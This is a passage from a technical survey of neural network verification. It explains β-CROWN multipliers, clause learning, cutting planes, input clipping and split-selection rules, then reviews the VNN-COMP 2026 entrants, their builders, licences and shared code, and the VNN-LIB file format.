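Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case. Ordinary bound propagation is much faster but uses only part of the information in a split. It can replace the chosen ReLU with zero or its input, but still takes the final maximum over the whole box, including inputs outside the case.

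*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with a multiplier β for each split. Suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on x₁ + x₂ in the case where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The limit over the box is 2, although the sum cannot exceed 0 in this case. β-CROWN subtracts β(x₁ + x₂), where β ≥ 0. Because x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, the subtraction never lowers the expression, so an upper limit on the new expression is also valid for the old one.

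The new expression, (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂), has a maximum of 2|1 − β| over the box. With β = 0 the limit is still 2, with β = ½ it is 1, and with β = 1 it is 0, the best possible. With β = 3 it is 4, which is useless but still correct. The verifier can therefore improve β with a few steps of gradient descent on the limit and stop after any step, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. For the opposite case, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, it adds the term instead of subtracting it.

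The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. If x₁ had to be at least 0.5, for example, the two ReLUs could never both be inactive, because that requires x₁ ≤ 0. For that case, β-CROWN can subtract β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ − x₂) = 2βx₁, which is at least β. The upper limit falls indefinitely as β grows, which proves that the case is empty. CROWN alone can't detect empty cases, so a complete verifier built on it still needs a linear-program solver.

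When the limits l and u are fixed and the slopes and multipliers are the best possible, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program with the splits included. It is faster because every case uses the same network weights and the same sequence of matrix multiplications, so a graphics chip can process thousands of cases in one batch. Linear-program solvers are hard to run in parallel like this.

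Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, allowing an hour for each. BaBSR and FSB in the table are rules for choosing which neuron to split, and the end of this section explains them.

| Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete (bounds on a graphics chip, no multipliers) | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
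| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN processed about 500 times as many cases as the linear programs in a tenth of the time. Part of this difference comes from hardware, and the figures for the first two methods are self-reported. Even so, the comparison shows that the approach works because a verifier can make far more splits when each one takes little computation.

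Fast splitting also did better than the tighter relaxations available at the time. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% of images, taking 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together, reached 44.5% in 136 seconds per image. A semidefinite method reached 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, according to the paper that introduced it. Of the seven networks tested, β-CROWN's lead over PRIMA was largest on this one. On the other six, it was between 0.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

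### Learning from settled cases

Plain branch and bound treats each case separately, so it may run into the same conflict repeatedly in different parts of the search. NeuralSAT avoids some of this repetition through clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds a conflict, it identifies the splits that caused it and records a rule, called a clause, that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

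Duong and colleagues illustrate this with five neurons. Suppose the verifier has made neuron 5 inactive at its third split and neuron 1 active at its sixth, and already has rules that every counterexample must satisfy:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2, and if neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are never both active.

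If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neurons 3 and 4 must both be active, which is impossible. The new clause is therefore "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". NeuralSAT returns to its third split, where neuron 5 is inactive, and immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. It drops the fourth and fifth splits, which had nothing to do with the conflict.

In the largest network tested, which had 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause can exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, though this is only one in every 65,536 of the total. Clauses with fewer neurons exclude more.

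The main experiment tested NeuralSAT on 60 difficult CIFAR-10 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It solved 58 of them, but only 38 when it couldn't restart its search. A restart discards all the splits but keeps the learned clauses, so the next attempt can use them while splitting in a different order. Clause learning was switched on in both runs, so the 53% gain is evidence that restarts help when combined with clause learning, but not that clause learning helps on its own. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses, solved all 60.

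A cutting plane uses the same kind of information to tighten the bounds. Written with the binary variables from the mixed-integer encoding, the clause above becomes the inequality a₁ ≤ a₅. Unlike the clause, the inequality is useful even before the verifier has split on either neuron, because it also restricts values between 0 and 1.

On the example network, a single cut can finish the proof that y ≤ 2.5. Suppose the verifier first examines the case in which both ReLUs are active. There y = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so any counterexample must satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, and the verifier adds this inequality as a cut. The mixed-integer encoding already requires r₁ ≤ 2a₁ and r₂ ≤ 2a₂, so y ≤ 2(a₁ + a₂) ≤ 2 in all the remaining cases. The cut excludes some genuine inputs, such as (1, 0), but the verifier has already shown that these are safe.

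GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to use cuts like this, with a multiplier for each cut. It can take the cuts from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives its cuts from cases that branch and bound has already settled. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares these two methods with β-CROWN and with its own method, clipping, which is explained below. The table gives the percentage of instances each method verified. The ceiling is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

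| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71 | 71.5 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42 | 47.5 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 49.5 | 51 | 49 | 51.5 | 65 |
| OVAL22 (CIFAR-10) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63 | 65.5 | 84 |
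| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69 | 70 | 72 | 78.5 |

BICCOS improved on β-CROWN by 4 to 17 percentage points on the first four benchmarks, but by only 1 to 1.5 points on the last two, whose networks have millions of weights. Clipping helped more than cuts on those larger networks. The cuts also take time to find and use. On CNN-A-Mix, the average time for a verified image rose from 4 seconds with β-CROWN to 9 with BICCOS and 10.5 with GCP-CROWN, although the two higher averages include some harder images that β-CROWN couldn't verify.

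### Splitting inputs and clipping the box

A verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons, which tightens the limits l and u for every neuron at once. In the example, splitting the box at x₁ = 0 gives an upper bound of 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right half. Splitting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The bounds on all three boxes are now below 2.5, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

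The number of boxes produced by splitting input ranges grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for a five-input ACAS Xu network and 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image. Verifiers therefore split inputs mainly when a network has few of them. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

Input splitting can also fail to finish when a property holds with no margin. For example, y ≤ 2 is true, and splitting on the two ReLUs proves it in three cases. But however finely the verifier divides the input box, some piece contains the corner (1, 1). In that piece, the second ReLU is unstable and its upper line stays slightly above the true value, so the bound on y stays slightly above 2.

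Clipping reduces the need for either kind of split by removing inputs that the verifier has already shown to be safe. In the example, the linear bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves y ≤ 2.5 only where x₁ ≤ 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ above 0.5. On the remaining strip, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper lines give y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the verifier proves the property without any splits.

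Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, has two clipping methods. One of them, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all of its inputs that satisfy a linear inequality. It calculates each new side with a simple formula, then uses the smaller box to update the limits on every neuron. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this update took 0.3 seconds per case, while repeating the full bound propagation could take 10 seconds.

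Relaxed clipping loses information when the inequality's boundary runs diagonally across the box. The split x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 removes half of the example's inputs, but the smallest box around the remaining half is still the original box. The upper limit for a later neuron that computes x₁ + 3x₂ would therefore stay at 4, even though its true maximum over the remaining inputs is 2.

Complete clipping finds the 2 by applying the inequality directly to the neuron's limits, using a multiplier as β-CROWN does. β-CROWN could do this for every hidden neuron too, but optimising all the limits is too slow, so verifiers usually keep the ones they computed before the first split. With one inequality, complete clipping finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting and searching a short list of values. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds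 per round for this procedure, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi at similar accuracy.

The clearest gains were on networks with few inputs, where α,β-CROWN splits the input box:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Time with relaxed clipping | Time with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
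| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| NN4Sys (networks used in computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on LSNC but cut the running time by only 27%, and on NN4Sys it halved the number of cases but made the verifier 80% slower. The number of cases is a poor measure of the benefit because clipping also makes each case take longer. Across the three benchmarks, the method solved only one more instance.

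Clipping mattered more on larger control problems. Zhou and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable, with a limit of three days. The verifier did not finish without clipping, but it took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 with complete clipping. When they enlarged the region of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

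### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search. A poor early split leaves two problems that are each almost as hard as the original, so the verifier does most of the work twice.

BaBSR estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound, using only a quick formula based on the neuron's limits and its effect on later layers. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist splits, then computes bounds for both cases of each one and picks the best. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues above, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of cases by 59% and the average time by 48%.

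Lookahead branching extends this to two levels. For each shortlisted neuron, it splits on that neuron, splits each resulting case again, and scores the results. It does this only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting, where a bad choice adds the most work, and then returns to a rule that needs less computation.

The score is higher when a split makes progress in both cases. In Marabou, if a split stabilises *a* neurons in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores 2.3.

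The trial splits can also reveal facts that hold for the whole problem. If a neuron's input is positive in both cases of a trial split, that input is always positive, and the verifier never needs to split on the neuron. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, whose rule for choosing slopes can make some bounds looser when the bounds used to compute them become tighter.

The reported gain of up to 57% more solved instances in Marabou comes from one benchmark, built from patterns of neuron activity, where Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 of 235 instances instead of 30. On 2,000 MNIST instances, the number solved with BaBSR rose only from 1,082 to 1,101. The larger gain also varied with the number of lookahead levels, which gave 36, 36, 47, 36, 36 and 45 solved instances, with no clear trend.

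On proofs that needed case splitting, α,β-CROWN was 15% to 24% faster on average with lookahead than with FSB, but it solved only two more instances (413 instead of 411). Lookahead's trial splits waste time on easy problems. One easy instance took Marabou 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

E-Globe chooses splits with the help of a stronger search for counterexamples. For a robustness property, both the search and the bounds concern the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's. Any allowed input with a negative margin is a counterexample. E-Globe represents each unstable ReLU exactly by writing its input as z = p − q and its output as p, where p and q are never negative and their product is zero. A nonlinear solver then looks for the input with the smallest margin. It may miss that input, but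 every solution corresponds to a real input (up to a tiny numerical tolerance), so the true minimum can't be higher than the margin it finds.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 0.03, this margin was on average within 0.003 of the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for a gradient attack. But the attack ran for only about 0.002 seconds, so the comparison is weak evidence about the longer attacks that verifiers normally use.

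E-Globe then favours splits that match the pattern of active and inactive neurons at the input it found, on the assumption that the true minimum is nearby. Li and colleagues compared this rule with FSB on one difficult instance. The lower bound on the margin rose faster with the new rule, mostly after about 200 rounds of splitting, but one instance doesn't show that the rule is better in general. E-Globe also stops once its upper and lower bounds on the margin are within a chosen tolerance of each other. If zero still lies between them, the property remains undecided, so E-Globe is formally incomplete.

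## How many tools are there, and who builds them?

Thirteen tools entered the VNN-COMP competition in 2026, and 16 different tools have appeared in its rankings since 2023. University groups built 14 of those 16. The competition gives only a minimum count, because many verifiers, including E-Globe, do not appear in its 2026 results.

### The first tools

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella made the first well-known attempt to formally verify a neural network in 2010, using a small network that predicted where an industrial robot arm would move its hand. They replaced the network with a coarser model and used a logic solver to look for a counterexample. If the counterexample did not hold for the real network, they refined the model and tried again. Few other tools appeared until 2017.

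Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built tools around many of the methods described in the previous two sections:

- Reluplex, from Stanford University, extended the simplex method. In 2019 its developers and their colleagues replaced it with Marabou.
- Planet, by Rüdiger Ehlers at the University of Bremen, combined a logic solver with the triangle relaxation.
- MIPVerify, from MIT, used mixed-integer programs.
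- AI2, from ETH Zurich, used zonotopes, and the same group's ERAN added the linear bounds of DeepPoly.
- ReluVal, from Columbia University, split the input box and kept track of how each neuron depends on the inputs.

Marabou is the only one of these seven to appear in the VNN-COMP rankings from 2023 onwards. The two pioneers of 2010 stayed active in the field longer than most of the tools did. Both co-wrote the paper behind VNN-LIB, the competition's property format, and Tacchella was on the team that entered the verifier NeVer2 in 2024.

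### Entrants by year

The number of teams entering the competition has fallen since 2021. Its reports list twelve teams for 2021, the first year with standard file formats, and eleven for 2022. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists only seven. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists eight, but one team withdrew during the evaluation.

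| Year | Teams that submitted | Tools ranked | Tools on a machine with a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2025 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2026 | 11 | 13 | 10 |

In 2026, the number of teams rose back to roughly its 2021 and 2022 level. The number of tools rose partly because two groups, at Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University, each entered two.

The move to graphics chips is a clearer trend than the growth in entrants. PyRAT, for example, ran on a 64-core machine without a graphics chip from 2023 to 2025 and switched to a machine with one in 2026. But a team that chooses a machine with a graphics chip may not depend on the chip. NNV uses it only for an extra method that gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs.

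The VNN-COMP website advertises "50+ Participants". That figure probably counts returning teams again each year, since the reports for 2021 to 2025 alone add up to 46 team entries.

More verifiers exist than enter the competition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put the number at "more than a dozen" in January 2025, six months after a competition with eight entrants. Entry is voluntary and takes some work. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, asked teams to register their interest by 24 March and to finish their scripts by 30 June. The scripts have to install the tool automatically, including any licences it needs, and then run it on each instance. Teams can publish a short paper in the host symposium's proceedings, and they don't have to travel.

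Some active tools were missing from the 2026 competition. Marabou last entered in 2024, yet two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier used it for their experiments. alabsystems' *ny*, a verifier that Andrew Yates wrote in Rust, offers intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, and has a command for running a competition instance, but it was not among the 2026 entrants. Its documentation describes it as research software that has not reached version 1.0. Two researchers in India developed INNVerS for the 2021 competition but did not submit it. Its successor, SobolBox, first entered in 2025. Verifiers for networks that control physical systems have a separate competition.

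The number of entrants can also overstate the variety of tools. SuperSimple uses the bound-propagation library of α,β-CROWN, so the two share much of their code. SobolBox looks for counterexamples by sampling a network and optimising its outputs. It sometimes reports a property as proved, but its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A strict count of independent programs that can prove properties would therefore be fewer than 13 for 2026.

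### The field in 2026

The table lists the entrants in order of their regular-track scores. The track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, and the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Builder | Main method | Machine | Instances solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and partners | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Graphics chip | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
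| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | Graphics chip | 3,108 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | CEA List, France | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Graphics chip | 2,679 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Clause learning with bound propagation | Graphics chip | 2,637 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | Star sets | Graphics chip | 1,991 | 1,149.5 |
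| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons | Graphics chip | 1,776 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | University of Kent | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Graphics chip | 2,048 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | Star sets and zonotopes | Graphics chip | 1,677 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | Attack, then linear bounds | Processor only | 1,551 | 665.3 |
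| ACT | University of New South Wales | Bound propagation, branch and bound | Graphics chip | 1,558 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | Star sets | Processor only | 1,378 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar | Sampling and optimisation | Processor only | 559 | 450.8 |
| Agate | David Shriver, unaffiliated | Attack, intervals, input splitting | Graphics chip | 254 | 0 |

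α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were far ahead of the rest. Only 65 points separated them, while PyRAT in third place was another 465 points behind. α,β-CROWN also earned all 600 available points in the extended track, followed by Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

Below the top two, the ranking depends heavily on how many benchmarks a tool can handle. Bright placed seventh, but it entered only 11 benchmarks because it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. It averaged 91 points on these, against 76 for PyRAT across all 24 and 78 for NeuralSAT across 22. Its rank may well understate its strength for someone who only needs to verify ordinary ReLU networks. The averages somewhat overstate its lead, though, because it skipped some of the hardest benchmarks.

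Agate's score of zero is also a poor measure of its methods. Shriver describes the tool as an early implementation. A last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, made its counterexamples invalid and led to heavy penalties.

Most of the people who run the competition also enter it. Six of the nine researchers who wrote the 2026 report belong to teams with a tool in the ranking. Entrants also supply many of the problems, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. A team could gain an advantage by proposing networks that suit its own tool, although participants vote on the benchmarks, which provides some check. The organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts, and in 2026 they released the evaluation platform so that anyone can repeat the runs on their own server.

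### Newcomers and departures

All seven tools ranked in 2025 returned in 2026. The table shows where they and the three tools that dropped out placed each year since 2023.

| Tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | – | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| nnenum | 5 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | – | – | 7 | 12 |
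| Marabou | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| NeVer2 | – | 6 | – | – |
| FastBATLLNN | 7 | – | – | – |

The most significant departure is Marabou, which placed second in 2023 and third in 2024. FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, works only on one special type of network and could enter only one benchmark. It has not returned, but the competition still uses that benchmark. NeVer2 handled only ReLU networks without convolutional layers and entered four benchmarks in 2024. One of its developers, Elena Botoeva of the University of Kent, is now on Bright's two-person team.

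The six new tools in 2026 were Vibecheck, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT and Agate. Most came from groups or people already active in the field. ACT differs from the others in its aims. Its developers at the University of New South Wales combine verification with software-testing methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs.

n2v is a direct successor to NNV. The Vanderbilt group wrote NNV in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and rebuilt it in Python to make it easier for machine-learning researchers to adopt. The new version has not caught up yet. It found more counterexamples than NNV (1,045 against 963) but proved far fewer properties (632 against 1,028), and finished 165 points behind. The group entered both tools in 2026, so for now n2v adds to the count without replacing anything.

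### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built one newcomer, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using mostly the Opus 4.8 model. Bak wrote about the project in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding". Vibe coding means building software by describing what it should do and letting an AI model write the code.

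Vibecheck uses almost all the known methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs and α-CROWN-style slope optimisation. It also has its own GPU branch-and-bound solver, which its developers call "maybe new". It ran on every benchmark in both tracks.

Vibecheck proved 1,947 properties and found 1,161 counterexamples in the regular track, compared with 1,982 and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers judged none of Vibecheck's answers incorrect. This matters for code written mainly by an AI model, because the competition's penalties for incorrect answers would quickly erase the lead of a verifier that made many mistakes.

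Comparing Vibecheck with nnenum, the same group's older verifier, gives some idea of what changed. Bak published nnenum's methods in 2020 and the tool in 2021, and Wehbe and Bak were on the team that entered it in 2026. nnenum solved 1,378 instances, while Vibecheck solved 3,108 after two months of development. Some of this difference comes from design choices that have little to do with who wrote the code. nnenum runs without a graphics chip and was built for ReLU networks, so the team entered it in only about half of the benchmarks.

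Vibecheck, which has two developers, scored within 3% of the winner, α,β-CROWN. The winner builds on seven published methods that researchers developed over several years, and its 2026 team had nine members, plus five other contributors named in the acknowledgements.

This is strong evidence that an expert can now build a competitive verifier with few resources, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could. Stony Brook University's *Stanley Bak* page lists neural network verification first among his research interests, and Bak has helped run VNN-COMP for years. Someone with that background knows which methods to combine and can recognise when a result looks wrong. Two months is also calendar time, so it doesn't show how many hours the developers worked or how much the model cost to run.

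The project had other advantages that a new kind of verifier would lack. The methods it combines were already published, and α,β-CROWN's code, the benchmarks and the results of past competitions are all public. At least 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from earlier years. A developer could therefore run each new version on thousands of realistic problems and compare its answers with those of older tools. AI coding agents benefit greatly from this kind of automatic feedback.

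Vibecheck therefore shows that known methods have become easier to implement, more than that better ones have become easier to invent. Even so, implementation has been a serious barrier in this field, because a tool must support dozens of network operations and run efficiently on a graphics chip before it can compete. If other groups can repeat the result, the number of entrants will probably become a less reliable measure of how many people work on verification, since a small team could enter several tools a year.

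### Licences, sponsors and industrial users

All of the top seven tools use paid software or are closed-source, according to their teams' descriptions. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck list the commercial solver Gurobi. α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks, NeuralSAT uses it for linear programs, and Bright can pass some cases to it as mixed-integer programs. NNV and CORA require MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, although CEA List, a French public research institute, offers a free licence for academic research.

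n2v, in eighth place, is the highest-ranked tool that needs no paid software. It is fully open-source and solves its linear programs with HiGHS, a free solver. SuperSimple, SobolBox and Agate need no paid software either, while ACT and nnenum can use Gurobi but do not require it. The core of α,β-CROWN (bound propagation and branch and bound) also runs without Gurobi, so paid software alone does not explain the top scores. The cost falls mainly on companies, since Gurobi gives free licences to academic users.

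alabsystems took the opposite approach with *ny*, which by policy uses no outside solver to reach an answer. Its developer instead supplies a solver of his own. This removes the licence problem but leaves one more complex program to write and check.

Running the competition costs money too. A tool that used its full time limit on every instance in both tracks of the 2026 competition would occupy a rented machine for 147.5 hours, or about six days. Two companies, MathWorks and SafeIntelligence, paid for the computing. Ladner and colleagues give the high cost as one reason for releasing the evaluation platform, which lets teams test tools on their own machines and may eventually allow the competition to stop using Amazon's. Much of the research behind the competition has public funding, including grants from the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency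 DARPA and the German Research Foundation.

MathWorks has also brought a university verifier, α,β-CROWN, into its commercial software, MATLAB. Since the first release of 2026, engineers have been able to install a support package that runs it. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the package on the collision-avoidance networks from the first section, as the sixth step of a project on verifying and deploying them. MathWorks probably built and documented the package because it expects customers to want it, but that doesn't show how many engineers use verifiers in real products.

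Aerospace companies have a more specific reason for interest, because certification authorities must approve any neural network they put in an aircraft. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark of three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last from its sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range, and others require it to move in the right direction when a reading changes.

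No company entered a tool under its own name in 2026. Companies have played only a small direct part in building the tools. One member of the PyRAT team works at the French software company OCamlPro, and the Japanese security company NRI Secure was among the organisations behind Marabou in 2023 and 2024.

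## What have the tools taken from one another?

Most of the techniques in today's verifiers came from other fields, and developers have since copied them from one another's tools. The table shows the main transfers. The third column names an early or well-known verifier that used each technique, and the last lists the 2026 competition entrants whose developers mention it in their descriptions.

| Technique | Source field | Early verifier | Entrants in 2026 |
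|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | Program analysis and control theory | AI2 | CORA, NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Vibecheck |
| Star sets | Control theory | NNV | NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck |
| Branch and bound | Optimisation | BaB | α,β-CROWN, ACT, Agate, Bright, PyRAT, Vibecheck |
| Clause learning | SAT solving | Planet | NeuralSAT |
| Cutting planes | Integer programming | MIPVerify, through its solver | α,β-CROWN |
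| Slope optimisation | Gradient methods from machine learning | α-CROWN | α,β-CROWN, Bright, SuperSimple, Vibecheck |

Neural network verifiers took zonotopes from both program analysis and control engineering. Program analysts used them to enclose every value a program's variables could take, and AI2 applied the same idea to a network by treating it as a program. PyRAT continues this approach. Control engineers used zonotopes to enclose every state a physical system could reach over time. CORA began as a toolbox for that purpose and was already in use in 2015, two years before Reluplex. It can still check a network as part of a larger system, such as a controller that must keep a car at a safe distance.

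Star sets spread partly through collaboration. Stanley Bak and NNV's developers co-wrote the 2020 paper that extended star sets to convolutional layers, and his group's verifier, nnenum, uses that method.

Some techniques needed reworking before they were useful in a fast verifier. MIPVerify could use cutting planes without extra work, because commercial mixed-integer solvers add them automatically. Using them in bound propagation on a graphics chip required a new method, GCP-CROWN (2022). Clause learning is not among α,β-CROWN's listed techniques, but BICCOS's cuts give the tool some of the same benefit.

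Developers are still borrowing ideas. ACT's search, for example, draws on Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to decide which case to examine next.

### Shared code

The α,β-CROWN team's library auto_LiRPA, published in 2020, lets other developers use linear bounds without implementing them from scratch. It has a bounding rule for each common operation, such as a convolution, a ReLU or a sine. Developers can support a new operation by adding one rule instead of writing a new verifier.

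SuperSimple relies on this library for all its proofs, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN roughly shows how much the rest of a leading verifier adds. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

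The comparison exaggerates the value of the extra machinery because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the CIFAR-100 benchmark excluded the images that plain CROWN could verify. A bug in the shared library could also affect both tools, so their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than agreement between two independently written programs.

Bright's developers used published methods, citing the papers behind DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, but wrote their own code in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. Bright and α,β-CROWN each solved 99 of the 100 indoor-robotics instances. On harder image classifiers Bright was behind, with 89 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 127 on CIFAR-100 and 104 to 139 on TinyImageNet. A two-person team can therefore reproduce much, but not yet all, of a leading verifier's performance from its papers.

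Vibecheck's second place shows that techniques from many families work well together, but the competition results don't show how much each one contributes.

### From verification to general optimisation

Techniques have also passed from verification back to optimisation. In November 2026, members of the α,β-CROWN team published GEAR, a solver that applies bound propagation to general nonlinear optimisation problems. It minimises a function over a box of inputs, subject to other constraints (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

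A verifier's usual bounds aren't enough for minimising under a constraint. For example, if the problem is to minimise x between 0 and 1 with the constraint x ≥ ½, a bound over the whole interval gives 0, and however often the solver splits the interval, the piece containing 0 keeps that bound. GEAR therefore adds λ(½ − x) to the objective, where λ ≥ 0. This term is never positive when the constraint holds, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the true minimum. With λ = 1, the sum is ½ everywhere, which is the exact minimum. β-CROWN's multipliers enforce splits in the same way.

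Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems with a three-minute limit on each. It solved 421, compared with 401 for Gurobi and 364 for the open-source solver SCIP. There were 16 problems that none of the six conventional global solvers in the comparison solved, and all 16 contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric functions.

GEAR is more useful as an addition to those six solvers than as a replacement for them. Together, the six solved 427 problems, including 22 that GEAR missed. They were much faster on easy problems, and GEAR solved none with more than 1,000 variables. Some of GEAR's lead may come from hardware, since it used a powerful graphics chip while the others ran on a 16-thread processor.

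The transfer also took a lot of new work. A standard verifier pipeline, with bound propagation, input splitting and an attack, solved none of the 505 problems. The attack ignores the constraints, and the pipeline doesn't keep the best valid point it finds. Adding conventional preprocessing and solving components raised the total to 219, and a search for valid points raised it to 269. Bounds that take the constraints into account and the clipping method from Clip-and-Verify together raised it to 366. The remaining gains came from tighter relaxations and a better splitting rule.

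### Common file formats

Without common formats, 13 tools and 24 benchmarks could require 312 separate translations. DNNV, a framework for running several verifiers on the same problem, translates each network and property into the form each tool accepts. Since 2021, the competition has instead required every tool to read networks in ONNX and properties in VNN-LIB.

The first version of VNN-LIB was easy to adopt but had serious gaps. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four:

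- It had no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted different versions of the language.
- It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into a single file, which was then not the file they would deploy. Merging also stopped verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.
- It had no number types, so a user couldn't specify whether a proof should apply to exact real numbers or to the rounded numbers that computers use.
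- It had no formal semantics (a precise definition of what each file means), so nobody could prove that a verifier interpreted a file correctly.

Benchmark designers had to work around these limits. One benchmark checks whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. Its designers couldn't express this relation between inputs and outputs in the property file, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by another linear layer. A power-grid benchmark has sines and cosines built into its networks because the property format doesn't support them.

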